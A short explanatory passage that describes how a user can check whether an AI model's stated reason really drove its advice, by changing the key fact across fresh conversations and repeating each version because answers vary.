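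A user can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If a model advises Victor to phone his client at the funeral because she could lose her home, he could ask again in a new conversation with only the $200 filing fee at stake. If the model still tells him to phone, the risk to her home was not needed for the verdict. It might still have been one of several sufficient reasons, so he would have to remove the others too. He would also need to ask each version several times, because the same model can approve a refund three times out of six.
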